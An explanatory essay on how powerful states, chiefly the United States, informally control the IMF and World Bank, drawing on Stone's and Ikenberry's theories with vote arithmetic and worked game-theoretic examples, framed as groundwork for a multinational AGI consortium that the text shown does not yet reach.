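# How Powerful States Informally Control Multilateral Institutions, and What This Predicts for a Multinational AGI Consortium

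## Votes, unwritten rules and the question of control

A multilateral institution is an organization that several states create by treaty to deal with a shared problem. It has a written charter, a permanent staff and rules about who decides. Examples include the International Monetary Fund (IMF, or the Fund), which lends to governments in financial crises, and the World Bank, which lends for economic development. Political scientists long based their models of these institutions on the charters. Informal governance theory starts from the observation that practice often departs from the charter, and that many of the departures favour the strongest member. Randall Stone, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, developed the main version of the theory by studying the IMF. The theory is also relevant to institutions that do not yet exist, such as a multinational AGI consortium,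 through which several states would jointly own or govern the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work).

The United States has about 17 per cent of the votes in the IMF, but Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, finds that it can take control of the Fund's decisions when a case matters enough to it. For ordinary borrowers in ordinary times, he finds that the members leave the staff broad authority. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, reports that he put the point about US control more bluntly in a talk on his later book, saying that the United States "runs the show". Stone compares the situation to a company with many small owners, where an investor with a minority stake can control the firm by making an effort that the others do not think worth making. The comparison does not fully explain US control,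 since the Fund's other owners include Japan and Germany, whose finance ministries are able to follow its decisions closely.

### How the IMF and the World Bank work on paper

The Fund's charter, the Articles of Agreement, dates from a conference at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. Each of the 191 members appoints a governor, usually its finance minister or the head of its central bank, and the governors together are the Fund's highest body. They normally meet once a year, according to the IMF, and may delegate all but certain reserved powers to an Executive Board. The board's 25 directors sit in Washington, where they run the Fund's business and approve its loans.

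Members elect the directors. The largest members each have their own director, while most of the others form groups that share one. The IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017) lists a group in which one director cast the votes of Belgium (65,571), Armenia (2,752) and other countries. Under the Articles, a director must cast all the group's votes as a unit, so Armenia could not have voted against its own group.

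The board chooses a managing director, who chairs its meetings, votes only to break a tie and heads a staff of about 3,100. According to an IMF description, the board works largely from papers that the Fund's management and staff prepare. Under the Articles, reproduced in full as a schedule to Canada's *Bretton Woods and Related Agreements Act* (1985), the staff owe their duty entirely to the Fund, and every member must refrain from all attempts to influence them. The Articles also require the Fund to have its principal office in the territory of the member with the largest quota, which is why it is in Washington.

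A quota is the sum that a member commits to the Fund, and it works much like a block of voting shares. Each member gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the Fund's unit of account) of quota, plus an equal portion of the "basic votes", which make up 5.502 per cent of the total. Divided among 191 members, the basic votes give each country about 0.029 per cent of the total. The remaining 94.5 per cent are allocated in proportion to quotas. The United States now has 17.4 per cent of quotas, which gives it 0.029 + 0.945 × 17.4, or roughly 16.5 per cent of the votes.

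The United States' formal position in the IMF was once much stronger. The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1944) assigned it a quota of $2,750 million out of about $8,800 million, or 31 per cent. An IMF table of November 2010 puts its share of the votes at 17.02 per cent before a reform agreed in 2006, which is the "17 per cent" Stone cites, and at 16.48 per cent under the changes proposed in 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025) gives 16.49 per cent.

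The World Bank has the same layers as the Fund, with governors, resident executive directors, a president and a staff, and its votes depend mainly on shareholdings. *China's funding of development institutions up sharply*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Business Times, puts the American shareholding at around 16 per cent, enough for a veto, and the Chinese one at around 6. The two institutions do different work, though the line between them has blurred. The Fund lends to countries running short of the foreign currency they need to pay for imports and debts. It pays out in instalments and attaches conditionality, the policy changes a borrower promises in return for the loan.

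### What 16.5 per cent can and cannot do

Suppose a decision needs *q* per cent of all votes and one member holds *s* per cent. The other members together hold 100 − *s* per cent, so that member can block the decision alone if 100 − *s* is less than *q*. For a decision that needs 85 per cent, any share above 15 per cent is enough to block. If the United States opposes such a decision, the other 190 members have only 83.51 per cent of the votes and fall 1.49 points short. The Articles set several thresholds, and whether a member can block a decision depends heavily on which one applies.

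| Decision | Majority required | Share that blocks it alone | Can the United States (16.49%) block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing quotas or the number of directors | 85% of all votes | More than 15% | Yes |
| Setting the charges on loans | 70% of all votes | More than 30% | No |
| Approving a loan | Majority of votes cast | More than half of votes cast | No |

The American veto has real effects. In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed on a package that would give emerging economies more weight. Key parts of it needed acceptance by 113 members with 85 per cent of the votes, and the package was still pending more than three years later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014). It took effect in January 2016. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017) shows that by then 149 members with 94.04 per cent of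 the votes had accepted the amendment on the board. They could not have reached that share without the United States.

Something similar is happening now. The governors approved another quota increase in 2023, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it cannot take effect without American participation, which Congress had not authorized as of December 2025. In April 2026 the chair of the ministerial committee that advises the governors called for the outstanding national approvals "with no further delay" (IMF, 2026). Six months later the US Treasury was still seeking congressional approval (IANS, *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*).

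The veto alone does not explain American influence over the Fund's lending. The 85 per cent rule covers changes to the institution itself, not individual loans. A veto can stop a quota increase, but it cannot produce a loan, soften its terms or restart a lapsed programme. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* comes close to treating the veto as the source of control when it moves from the 85 per cent rule to the Fund's appeal as a vehicle for American influence in crises, with Argentina as the example.

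The United States does not have enough votes to decide ordinary loans alone. If every member votes, it needs another 33.5 percentage points to pass a loan, or about 40 per cent of the votes that other members hold. Support from Japan and China, at their 2017 shares of 6.16 and 6.09 per cent, would bring it to only about 29 per cent. Members with about 60 per cent of the non-American votes could approve a loan that Washington opposed. The United States would still lack a majority if attendance were low. The board's quorum is a majority of directors with at least half of all voting power, and at that minimum the United States would hold a third of the votes present.

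Voting rules alone don't account for American influence, even if vetoes and abstentions contribute to it. The United States could use its veto to block a quota increase until other members gave way on a particular loan, but the Articles contain no such bargain. Abstentions could also give a minority share more weight by reducing the number of votes cast. According to PONARS Eurasia, Stone reports that states opposed to the American position mostly abstain, but no voting rule explains why. In any case, the board's decisions are almost always unanimous.

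### Formal, informal and structural power

Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, defines informal governance as the systematic influence of unwritten rules, shared expectations or norms that substantially modify or replace an organization's treaty provisions. Because the influence must be systematic, one favour to one borrower would not count, but a settled expectation that certain borrowers get favours would. Within this framework, he distinguishes three kinds of power that people tend to lump together as "influence" in everyday talk.

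*Formal power* consists of the rights that an organization's rules assign: votes, vetoes, committee seats. The American veto over quota changes is an example.

*Informal power* is the ability to get outcomes inside an organization by going outside normal channels. Stone's definition includes the drawbacks of doing so, which are mostly bad publicity and damage to the organization's standing. Without these drawbacks, the leading state would have no reason to hold back. Executive directors ordinarily take no part in negotiating loans, but in the 1990s senior US Treasury officials were closely involved in the details of the Fund's talks with Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea. This is hard to reconcile with the duty to leave the staff alone, though the Articles do not define an "attempt to influence".

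*Structural power* comes from outside the organization. A state has it when it has attractive *outside options*, meaning things it can obtain by acting alone or through another forum, and using them would harm other states. The US Federal Reserve used one such option in 2008 and 2009, when it lent directly to Europe and South Korea through currency swaps without needing an IMF decision. Trade is a clearer example of structural power because the harm to others is easier to see. The United States can often get more from bilateral bargaining than from the World Trade Organization (WTO), and a world of bilateral deals is worse for countries with less to bargain with. Stone adds that a state gets the most out of structural power when it never has to use it openly.

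Even the leading state's outside options can be worse than they look. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), Stone points out that the Federal Reserve is legally independent of the president, and that Congress restricted the Treasury's own emergency fund after the Treasury used it for Mexico in 1995. The United States generally cannot respond to a foreign financial crisis as quickly or with as much money as the IMF can, so it has more reason to want the IMF to work than its size alone would suggest.

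Weaker states also have outside options, though poorer ones, and these limit what they will tolerate. The *participation constraint* is the condition that membership must be worth more to a state than leaving. A state considers all the benefits and burdens of membership, including the unwritten privileges of powerful members, and what it expects over time, so a single bad outcome need not drive it out. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics around Russia, is an example. Stone describes research by Anastassia Obydenkova and Alexander Libman in which these governments sign some agreements and decline others, depending on how far each wants to appease Russia without becoming too deeply entangled.

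In ordinary speech, *legitimacy* means something like rightful authority, but Stone uses it to mean an organization's ability to win voluntary participation, which is a matter of behaviour more than of moral judgement. His example is the IMF, which in his view leaned so far towards American preferences that it lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world. The IMF still has 191 members, so that loss cannot have taken the form of mass exit. It would have to show up in subtler behaviour, such as reluctance to borrow or to contribute.

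Measured by quotas, the formal voting power of the United States has roughly halved since 1944. According to Stone, its control has not fallen proportionally, because informal practices allowed it to keep decisive influence while giving up most of its formal means of control.

### Two simple views and their difficulties

Critics of the IMF have tended to believe either that international organizations have escaped the control of the governments that created them or that they are mere tools of the strongest government. Stone notes that the two criticisms cannot both be true, and he thinks each has its own problems.

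Whoever hires an agent must either pick one with similar aims or keep watch over it, and the runaway-agency view holds that the member states have failed at both. The economist Roland Vaubel and others in the public-choice tradition argue that the Fund's staff also have a motive to expand its role, since more borrowers and more intrusive conditions make the Fund more important, which helps their careers. Some of the record fits this view. Only 26 per cent of the Fund's disbursements carried substantial conditionality in the 1970s, compared with 66 per cent by the end of the 1980s. A 1998 programme for Ukraine contained 227 separate requirements.

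This view does not explain why governments kept delegating so much. If they could neither choose a trustworthy agent nor supervise it, they should have refused. Under the Articles, the managing director works under the direction of the Executive Board, which can dismiss the director at any time by an ordinary majority. That makes rather weak the possible defence that governments lost authority gradually and now find it hard to recover. Conditionality also began with the United States, not the staff, and the rest of the membership objected to it. If the staff wanted to maximize conditions, the most desperate borrowers should have received the widest range of them. Stone examined records of IMF programmes in 96 countries between 1992 and 2002 and found that the Fund had not exploited vulnerability in this way.

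The mere-tool view, which Stone associates with Stephen Krasner and Susan Strange, holds that the Articles, the weighted votes and the lending criteria merely disguise American power. This view also has evidence behind it. Many studies find that the Fund's major shareholders skew who receives loans and later weaken the enforcement of conditions, and the shareholder involved is almost always the United States. Marc Leland, a Treasury official under Ronald Reagan, described the IMF as "a convenient conduit for U.S. influence".

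If the Fund's policies simply reflect what Washington wants, it is not clear why weaker states join and stay. Some borrowers may well have no real choice because they are about to run out of foreign currency, which suggests that their membership is not entirely voluntary. I think it is harder to explain why the richer members tolerate an arrangement that favours Washington, since they seldom need to borrow, supply much of the money and could outvote the United States on any loan if they combined.

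Stone argues instead that weaker members get more say over routine business than their power alone would give them, and in return let the leading state take control in emergencies. On this account, the danger in delegating to an organization is that its strongest member will capture it, and states should delegate broadly only where their long-term aims are similar. The account also predicts, as neither simple view does, that American intervention will reduce the number of loan conditions, because Washington intervenes to do a client a favour. The United States should intervene only for countries that matter to it strategically, and only when they badly need the money.

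## Why a leading state accepts rules at all

Stone's account begins with an existing organization, so it doesn't explain why the United States, poised to dominate world politics in the mid-1940s, helped write charters that gave other countries votes. The best-known answer is in *After Victory* (2000), in which the political scientist John Ikenberry studied what the winners of major wars did with their power. He argues that a winner can gain from *strategic restraint*, accepting limits on its own power in return for the lasting cooperation of others.

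### The bargain after a victory

A major war destroys the old rules and leaves one state with what Ikenberry calls a "windfall" of power. The winner can dominate the other states, using its strength to win every dispute over who gets what. It can also abandon them and go home, or try to turn its advantage into an order they will support.

The winner of a war has reason to build an agreed order because its lead is unusually large just after the war and will probably shrink as other countries recover. As an invented example, suppose domination would bring the winner 10 units of benefit in the first year and one unit less each year after that, while an agreed order would bring 7 units every year. The totals are equal after seven years, at 49 units each, and from then on the agreed order is ahead. This holds only if the other states keep to the agreement after the winner has weakened.

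Weaker states also have to agree to the rules, and they have reasons not to. A weak state that ties itself closely to a very strong one may be dominated by it, or abandoned if it relies on the strong state for protection. If it expects the leader to decline, it may gain by waiting for better terms. Ikenberry's solution is the *binding institution*, an alliance or other body that ties states together and limits when and how each can use its power. The leading state gives up some immediate gains, and the others commit themselves to arrangements that favour it. He thinks such commitments are "sticky" because routines and organizations grow up around them and make alternatives harder to adopt.

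Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution, under which a party that loses an election can accept defeat because the winner cannot use office to ruin it or shut it out for good. A constitution limits what he calls the "returns to power", meaning what anyone can do with a temporary advantage. He presents this as an ideal type that no postwar settlement fully matched.

The bargain is more likely when the gap in power is wide, because the leading state can more easily give up short-term gains and the weaker states have more reason to want limits on what it can do. It is also more likely when the states are democracies.

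### 1815, 1919 and 1945

Britain led the settlement after the Napoleonic Wars and tried to use institutions to restrain power among the victors. The great powers began holding regular conferences, but a proposed general guarantee of each other's security failed. Ikenberry's main explanation is that the governments, mostly monarchies, could not make promises that others would trust. The clearest example was the Russian tsar Alexander I, whose foreign policy was personal and eccentric.

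In 1919 the Western victors were democracies, and the American president, Woodrow Wilson, had an ambitious plan for a League of Nations. European leaders feared that the United States would dominate or abandon them, and they wanted it to commit to their security. Ikenberry believes a bargain was within reach. He blames its failure on Wilson's stubbornness about law and institutions, poor use of American power, missed opportunities, and conflicts of interest among the allies.

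Both conditions were strongest in 1945. The American lead was greater than in 1919 and greater than Britain's had been in 1815, and the European democracies were eager for commitments. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the Bretton Woods institutions, the United Nations, the NATO alliance and a security treaty with Japan. Roland, a historian who reviewed the book, points out that in Ikenberry's account Washington built two orders at this time, one to contain the communist bloc and another to bind the democracies together. The theory of restraint applies to the second. Glaser (2019) objects that the whole idea of a liberal international order is also about relations among members and neglects their relations with states outside.

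Democracy matters to the argument because other states have little reason to trust a promise of restraint that one ruler can quietly drop. American politics was comparatively open, so foreign governments could see policy taking shape and had chances to press their case before Washington decided, which Ikenberry calls "voice opportunities". But democracy can also prevent a commitment, as it did when Wilson could not win enough support at home for the United States to join the League of Nations.

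The three cases are a weak test of Ikenberry's theory. The power gap and the number of democracies both peaked in 1945, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed, and Ikenberry explains the failure of 1919 mostly by factors outside his theory. Roberts (2001), in *Pushing Restraint*, complained from a historian's perspective that Ikenberry's book needed more history.

Ikenberry (1998), in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, puts more weight on what happened after 1989. The Western alliances did not loosen once the Soviet threat had gone, although many realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, had expected them to. Ikenberry credits binding institutions and American restraint. He also argues that the Soviet leadership accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because Western institutions made it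 less likely that anyone would exploit Soviet weakness.

### Do institutions bind a hegemon?

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised the book but doubted its central idea, that interlocking institutions effectively limit a hegemon's power. Institutions, he wrote, "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". A strong state can use an institution it controls to bind weaker states without being bound itself, while an institution independent of that state lacks the power to bind it. Schweller attributed the peace among the Western allies to American intentions. In his account, other democracies had no reason to fear the United States, and the institutions lasted because relations were already good.

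In *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a 2002 set of letters by Jervis, Nau and Schweller, Henry Nau agreed that Ikenberry had overstated the role of institutions. Nau observed that, by Ikenberry's own analysis, the gap in power and the type of state determine whether a binding order emerges, so institutions are not the primary cause.

Robert Jervis, who offered the best defence of institutions, accepted that they are too weak to stop a major power whose leaders have decided to break the rules. He argued that they work earlier, by shaping what those leaders want and which tools they have. NATO, for example, met many of West Germany's needs for security and status, which is much of the reason Germany has no nuclear weapons today. Habit and domestic supporters can also keep a state cooperating. Jervis thought these effects were weaker on the United States, because its power and insularity let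 it resist them.

Schweller replied that such a claim is very hard to disprove, since its defenders can always say there would have been more violations without the institutions. He proposed testing whether states depart from institutional rules less often over time, even while the leading state declines, as they should if Jervis is right. More frequent departures during a clear decline would suggest that the institutions had little effect of their own. The American withdrawals from international bodies in 2025 and 2026 seem to favour Schweller, though his test requires agreement that the United States is in decline.

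In his later writing, Ikenberry answers Schweller mostly by stressing what a state loses by breaking the rules. In the 2001 edition of the book, he had already warned American officials that restraint was what had made their power "durable and acceptable". After the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, he described George W. Bush's grand strategy as a "radical departure" from the American approach since the Second World War. He added in the same comment, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *John Ikenberry at TPMCafes*, that the world "has bitten back". In *The Rise of China and the Future of the West* (2008), Ikenberry argued that the American-led order could absorb a stronger China and remain dominant, but only if Washington worked to strengthen that order.

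In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), he reassessed the book in light of these events, the debate about an American empire, and the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. He has conceded that his early claims about continuity after 1989 were too strong.

These replies support a weaker claim than the one Schweller attacked. If the Iraq War was a departure from restraint that hurt the United States, institutions may increase the harm a state suffers for acting alone, but they did not prevent the war. The argument about China depends on a choice by Washington that the institutions could not guarantee.

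### A leader that needs help with free riders

Another explanation for institution-building does not depend on democracy or a fear of domination. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008) models cooperation as the repeated production of a public good, which all states enjoy whether or not they contribute to it. In each period the leading state, which is the largest, names a group of contributors and demands the same level of effort, *a*, from each. A country of size *s* then produces *s* × *a*ᵇ of the good at a cost of *a*ᶜ. Because *b* is below 1 and *c* is above 1, each extra unit of effort produces less and costs more than the one before. No country, including the leader, gains by contributing alone.

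The threat of punishment keeps the group together. If a member shirks, everyone stops producing for *T* periods. Two conditions set the minimum member size, *s*. In both, *C* is the combined size of the contributors other than the leader, *L* is the leader's size, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight states give to the next period.

- The member must prefer contributing to a free ride followed by punishment: *s* ≥ [(1 − δᵀ⁺¹)*a*ᶜ⁻ᵇ − (δ − δᵀ⁺¹)(*C* + *L*)] / (1 − δ).
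- The leader must prefer stopping production for a while to carrying on without the shirker: *s* ≥ (1 − δᵀ)(*C* + *L* − *a*ᶜ⁻ᵇ).

The condition on the member's choice creates a trade-off between depth and breadth. The same effort burdens a small country as much as a large one but adds less to the total, so heavier demands drive out the smallest contributors first. In one of the paper's examples, the leader has a size of 0.86 and faces five countries of sizes 0.02, 0.17, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.85. With all five in the group, the most it can profitably demand is 13.89. If it leaves out the smallest, it can demand 14.98. This hardly changes its own payoff, which goes from 7.955 to 7.958, but raises total production from 23.79 to 25.12.

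The condition on the leader's choice shows why size can be a handicap. As *L* grows, a member must be larger for the leader to threaten it credibly. A very large state loses so much by halting production that a small country can expect it to keep producing whatever the small country does. Stone and colleagues give the example of foreign aid, which the United States provided almost alone in the early Cold War. It could credibly make its contributions depend on those of its allies only after their economies had grown.

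They also simulated thousands of randomly drawn worlds, holding the combined size of the other states at 2 while the leader's size rose from 0.65 to 1. The averages show larger leaders demanding more from smaller groups:

| World | Effort demanded, smallest to largest leader | Combined size of contributors, smallest to largest leader |
|---|---|---|
| Many small states | 1.80 to 2.86 | 0.88 to 0.64 |
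| Fewer, more evenly sized states | 5.04 to 7.40 | 1.25 to 1.09 |

A leading state can also deal with free riders by excluding them from the benefits, as it does when it replaces general trade rules with bilateral deals. Exclusion places a burden on the leader, but leaders above a certain size prefer to bear it. Alternatively, the leader can build an institution, which in the model speeds up the response to cheating, so that a shirker free-rides for one period instead of two. The leader can then demand deeper cooperation from a broader group, but only a sufficiently large leader gains enough to justify setting up the institution. Smaller leaders lean towards broad, shallow cooperation open to all. The very largest still prefer exclusion where its burden is light, so the model predicts that a large leader will build institutions only where the burden of exclusion is heavy.

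On this view the multilateralism of the 1940s is hard to explain, because the United States was then large enough to be tempted by bilateral deals. Stone and colleagues argue that excluding allies would have done the United States too much harm, because its rivalry with the Soviet Union meant it needed them to be prosperous. That explanation fits NATO better than the IMF, whose charter dates from July 1944, when the Soviet Union was still an American ally. Ikenberry's account fits the date better, since he holds that the logic of mutual commitment predated the Cold War.

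The prediction of narrow groups also depends on the assumption that the leader asks every state for equal effort. If the leader could set a separate quota for each country, it would do better and every state could take part. Stone and colleagues reject separate quotas as unrealistic, partly because real agreements usually follow general rules, such as the IMF's practice of basing contributions roughly on economic size. They say they cannot yet verify the prediction that larger leaders bring about more intensive cooperation.

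### Binding and a way out

Ikenberry and Stone both expect a leading state to hold back in ordinary times and to get lasting cooperation in return. They differ over what the leader gives up. In Ikenberry's theory, institutions reassure weaker states because they limit how the leader can use its advantage, especially when it most wants to use it. In Stone's later theory of informal governance, the leader can still escape the rules, but it loses something by doing so.

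The two theories can't be reconciled by assuming that Stone's leading state finds it harder to depart from the rules. If departing were hard enough, that state would behave like Ikenberry's, but Stone's bargain would fail, because the leading state shares routine decisions on the understanding that it can take control in an emergency. Ikenberry notes that the United States tried after 1945 to lock other states in while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible". He seeks to explain the limits it nevertheless accepted, whereas Stone's theory also depends on the freedom it kept.

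The theories therefore make different predictions when following the rules would seriously harm the leading state's interests. Ikenberry's logic implies that the state will usually comply, because restraint that gave way under pressure would not reassure other states. Stone expects it to bypass the rules, and expects the other members to have taken this into account when they joined.

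## The exchange of routine votes for control in emergencies

If the other members expect the leading state to set the rules aside whenever they hurt it badly, they need a reason to share an organization with it. Stone argues that their extra say over routine business compensates them for its control in emergencies. He describes informality as a concession by the weak to the strong.

### Why a strong state's promises carry less weight

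Suppose every member of an organization promises to follow its rules even when a decision goes badly against it. A small country that depends on the organization will probably keep its word, because leaving would hurt it more than the decision. A state with a good outside option would do better to leave, and the other members know this when they negotiate the charter. Such a state cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that would severely damage its interests, even if its leaders mean what they say at the time.

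The problem is worse between states than in most other settings. *A theory of international organization* (2011), the second chapter of Stone's *Controlling Institutions*, also applies the argument to companies and domestic politics, but suggests that outside options matter most where institutions are only partly developed, as in world politics. A state that leaves an international organization usually faces nothing comparable to the lawsuit a shareholder can face for breaking a contract.

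Scholars had studied powerful states' outside options before Stone. Lloyd Gruber argued that the country most able to "go it alone" has the most bargaining power, and Erik Voeten argued that a superpower's ability to act outside the UN Security Council allows agreements that other members would otherwise veto (both cited in Verdier 2015, *The dilemma of informal governance with outside option as solution*). Stone adds that outside options also affect when an organization's written rules apply.

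Members rarely write the exchange down. Stone thinks they don't need to, because powerful states will find ways to tilt decisions unless something prevents them. Researchers therefore usually have to infer the bargain from how states behave, and a sceptic could say that weaker members merely tolerate what they cannot stop. Stone would have to reply that weaker members could often have made interference harder when they designed the organization, and chose not to.

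Stone calls this arrangement *conditional delegation*. The staff need little supervision in ordinary times because the main members broadly agree on their aims and the organization recruits people who share them. The formal rules determine outcomes whenever the leading state doesn't intervene. If the leading state intervenes too often, the organization becomes less useful to it.

If Stone's account is right, the leading state should often be outvoted on matters it cares little about, and the United States is. *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2026) cites an April 1978 State Department report on more than 500 loans that international lenders had put to a vote since January 1977. The United States had voted against 10 and abstained on 17, and the lenders approved all 27. Between 1992 and 1996, its representatives at the development banks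 cast more than 100 votes against loans on environmental grounds, and the boards approved nearly all of those loans. These defeats fit Stone's account if the loans were unimportant to the United States, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that it had little influence over development lending.

There is less evidence that the weaker members receive extra votes. According to Malis and colleagues, the United States holds 16.97 per cent of the capital of the World Bank's main lending arm and 16.05 per cent of the votes, a gap of less than one percentage point. Germany holds 4.3 per cent of the capital and 4.1 per cent of the votes. Any surplus votes therefore go to smaller shareholders, not to rich members like Germany, whose acquiescence is the hardest to explain. Capital is an imperfect measure, because Stone compares formal power with a state's overall capabilities. He also argues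 that the other leading states have a separate motive for accepting American privileges, because these make the organization more valuable to the United States and leave it less inclined to act elsewhere.

### The game, step by step

In the third chapter of his book, Stone turns this argument into a formal game, which specifies who can do what, in which order, and what each player gets. Malis and colleagues describe it as a game of complete information, so every player knows what the others want. The staff have no strategic role, and the leading state can veto a decision after the organization has made it.

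The order of moves below is a reconstruction from that description and Stone's verbal summaries, and his equations may divide the steps differently. The two players are the leading state and the other members, treated as a single player.

1. The members design the organization. They divide the votes, decide how much to delegate and make informal interference more or less costly.
2. Each side decides whether to join.
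3. An issue comes up, and both sides see how much the leading state cares about it.
4. The organization makes a decision under its formal rules.
5. The leading state accepts the decision, overrides it at some cost, or uses its outside option.

The last three steps repeat for as long as both sides remain members.

The usual way to solve such a game is *subgame perfection*, which requires every player to choose its best available move at each turn. This rules out threats and promises that a player would not carry out. The solution works backwards from the last step. In step 5, the leading state picks whichever of its three moves is worth most to it. Anticipating this, the other members can work out in step 2 how often it will override them and whether membership is still worthwhile. In step 1, they look for a design that keeps both sides in. The leading state's ability to leave affects all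 of these choices, even if it never leaves.

Malis and colleagues object that a veto after the fact fits decisions that need 85 per cent of the votes, such as quota changes, better than it fits ordinary loans, which the United States cannot block alone. The objection is strong if the veto in the game stands for a legal right. But Stone's wider theory is about influence that does not depend on votes, such as Treasury officials shaping a loan before the board sees it, so the reconstruction lets the leading state override any decision if it accepts a loss. The game still does not explain where this ability comes from. Malis and colleagues' own model, in which the staff have separate aims, provides part of the explanation.

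In his earlier work on the IMF, Stone attributes American control partly to an advantage in gathering information. The assumption of complete information also rules out this advantage, because it means that all players know the same things.

### A worked example

A small example shows how the pieces fit together. The figures are an illustration, not Stone's.

The analysis starts with the leading state because it moves last. Suppose that on a minor matter it gets 0 if it follows the rules and 8 if it overrides them, minus what it loses by overriding. On a major matter it gets −40 if it follows the rules, 5 if it leaves the institution, and 20 if it overrides the rules, again minus what it loses by overriding. Leaving over a minor matter is never worthwhile.

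On a major matter, the leading state is 45 units better off leaving than obeying, so nobody would believe a promise to obey. Whether it overrides instead depends on the cost of an override, *c*. On a minor matter, it overrides only if 8 − *c* is more than 0, so any *c* above 8 stops it. On a major matter, it prefers overriding to leaving if 20 − *c* is more than 5, so *c* must be below 15.

| Cost of overriding | Leading state's choice on a minor matter | Leading state's choice on a major matter |
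|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | Override | Override |
| Between 8 and 15 | Follow the rules | Override |
| Above 15 | Follow the rules | Leave |

The bargain Stone describes arises only if interference costs a powerful state between 8 and 15. He argues that the cost must be high enough to keep interference from becoming routine. If it is too high, the state may disengage from the organization, which makes cooperation less valuable for everyone else.

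Now take a weaker member. It gains 10 in an ordinary year, loses 30 in a year when the leading state overrides it, and would get 2 a year outside the organization. If overrides happen in a share *p* of years, its average result is:

10(1 − *p*) − 30*p* = 10 − 40*p*

The member stays as long as 10 − 40*p* is at least 2, so it will tolerate overrides in at most 20 per cent of years (*p* ≤ 0.2).

The two calculations depend on each other, because the cost of overriding determines how often overrides happen. Suppose major matters come up in 10 per cent of years and minor ones in 30 per cent, never in the same year. If the cost is 10, the leading state overrides only on major matters, and the member averages 6 a year and stays. If the cost is 5, the leading state also overrides on minor matters, so overrides happen in 40 per cent of years. The member's average then falls to −6 and it leaves.

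Weaker members have a reason to tolerate overrides only if they look fairly far ahead. Raising the cost above 15 would end overrides, but the leading state would then leave when the first major matter came up. Suppose this happens in the tenth year, the leading state never returns, and the organization without it is worth no more to the others than the 2 units a year they could get outside. After ten years, a member of this rigid organization has collected 92 units, while a member of an organization that allows overrides has only 60, because it has just lost 30 in an override. The two draw level after fourteen years, at 100 units each. After twenty years, when a second override has taken place, the member that accepted overrides is ahead by 120 to 112.

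More formal power makes overrides easier to tolerate. A member with more votes gets its way more often on routine business, so its gain in an ordinary year rises. If *g* is that gain, *h* the loss from an override and *o* the value of the outside option, the highest share of years with overrides that the member will accept is:

*p* = (*g* − *o*) / (*g* + *h*)

With *h* still at 30 and *o* at 2, the limit rises as follows:

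| Member's gain in an ordinary year | Highest tolerable share of years with overrides |
|---|---|
| 6 | 11% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 14 | 27% |
| 20 | 36% |

In the simplest form of this exchange, the leading state gives up votes on matters it hardly cares about, and the other members accept more overrides on the matters it cares about most. Each extra unit a member gains from routine votes increases the overrides it will accept by slightly less than the previous unit did. A member with a better outside option accepts fewer overrides. If it could get 6 a year outside the institution instead of 2, it would accept overrides in only 10 per cent of years instead of 20 per cent.

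The formula assumes, as Stone's participation constraint does, that the member judges its membership over many years. If the member could avoid the loss by leaving in the middle of an override, staying would leave it 32 units worse off that year than leaving. With overrides in 10 per cent of years, membership leaves it only 4 units a year better off on average, so it would need eight years to make up the difference.

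### How members make interference cheap or costly

The example treats the cost of an override as a given number, but in a real organization it depends on procedures. Stone (2011), in *Conclusions*, describes voting and informal influence as coexisting ways of making collective decisions. He considers the choice of procedures that encourage or discredit informal influence critical to designing an organization. He argues that formal rules generally protect the weak, while informal practices mainly serve the powerful.

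Stone argues that the most important design choice is what kind of authority members delegate, and to whom. Powerful states can interfere most easily when members give discretion to an executive, such as the management of the IMF, and the Fund's weak board and opaque decision-making make interference easier still. Courts and tribunals are much harder to influence because judges have to justify their decisions by legal reasoning, and a government that pressures them looks illegitimate. Stone's example is the WTO's dispute settlement procedure. Legislative bodies fall in between because states deliberate in the open, but a powerful state can still influence what reaches the agenda.

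A change at the World Bank suggests that procedures do affect how easily governments can interfere. Stone describes research by Kevin Morrison on the Bank's fund for its poorest borrowers. In the 1980s, developing countries with a seat on the Bank's board received more than their share of this money. Their advantage faded and eventually disappeared after the Bank tied the money to staff assessments of each country's performance. These countries were not great powers, so the leading state is not the only one that can have informal influence. But the United States and other large donors had used informal power to push the reform through, by linking their contributions to it. The case is therefore better evidence that rules can restrain weaker members than that they can restrain the leading one.

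The leading state may be unable to get an exception at all in an organization like the UN Security Council, where four other permanent members hold vetoes. Stone notes that when the Council failed to support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq, the United States marginalized it. In the worked example's terms, the cost of an override was above 15.

### When the balance shifts

A theory of this kind is most useful if it predicts how organizations will differ. Such predictions, which economists call *comparative statics*, describe how an outcome changes when one condition changes and the others stay fixed. Stone makes several about how informal organizations are and how much their members delegate.

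He expects more informality where power is more unequal, and the worked example shows why. If the leading state's outside option on a major matter improves from 5 to 10, the penalty for an override must be below 10, instead of below 15, to keep it in. The other members have to reduce that penalty or lose the leading state. If the outside option reaches 12, the penalty would have to be below 8 to keep the leading state in and above 8 to stop it from interfering in routine matters. No design can do both, so in this example, at least, the leading state is too powerful for the bargain to work.

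Volatile interests should also increase informality. A state's interests are volatile when it cares little about most decisions and a great deal about a few that nobody can predict. Stone's example is the European Union, where governance is more informal in security policy than in trade. In the worked example, volatility also means that the leading state has to give up more control over routine business to keep members from leaving. If major matters came up in one year out of four, a member gaining 10 in an ordinary year would leave, because it would need about 12.7 to stay.

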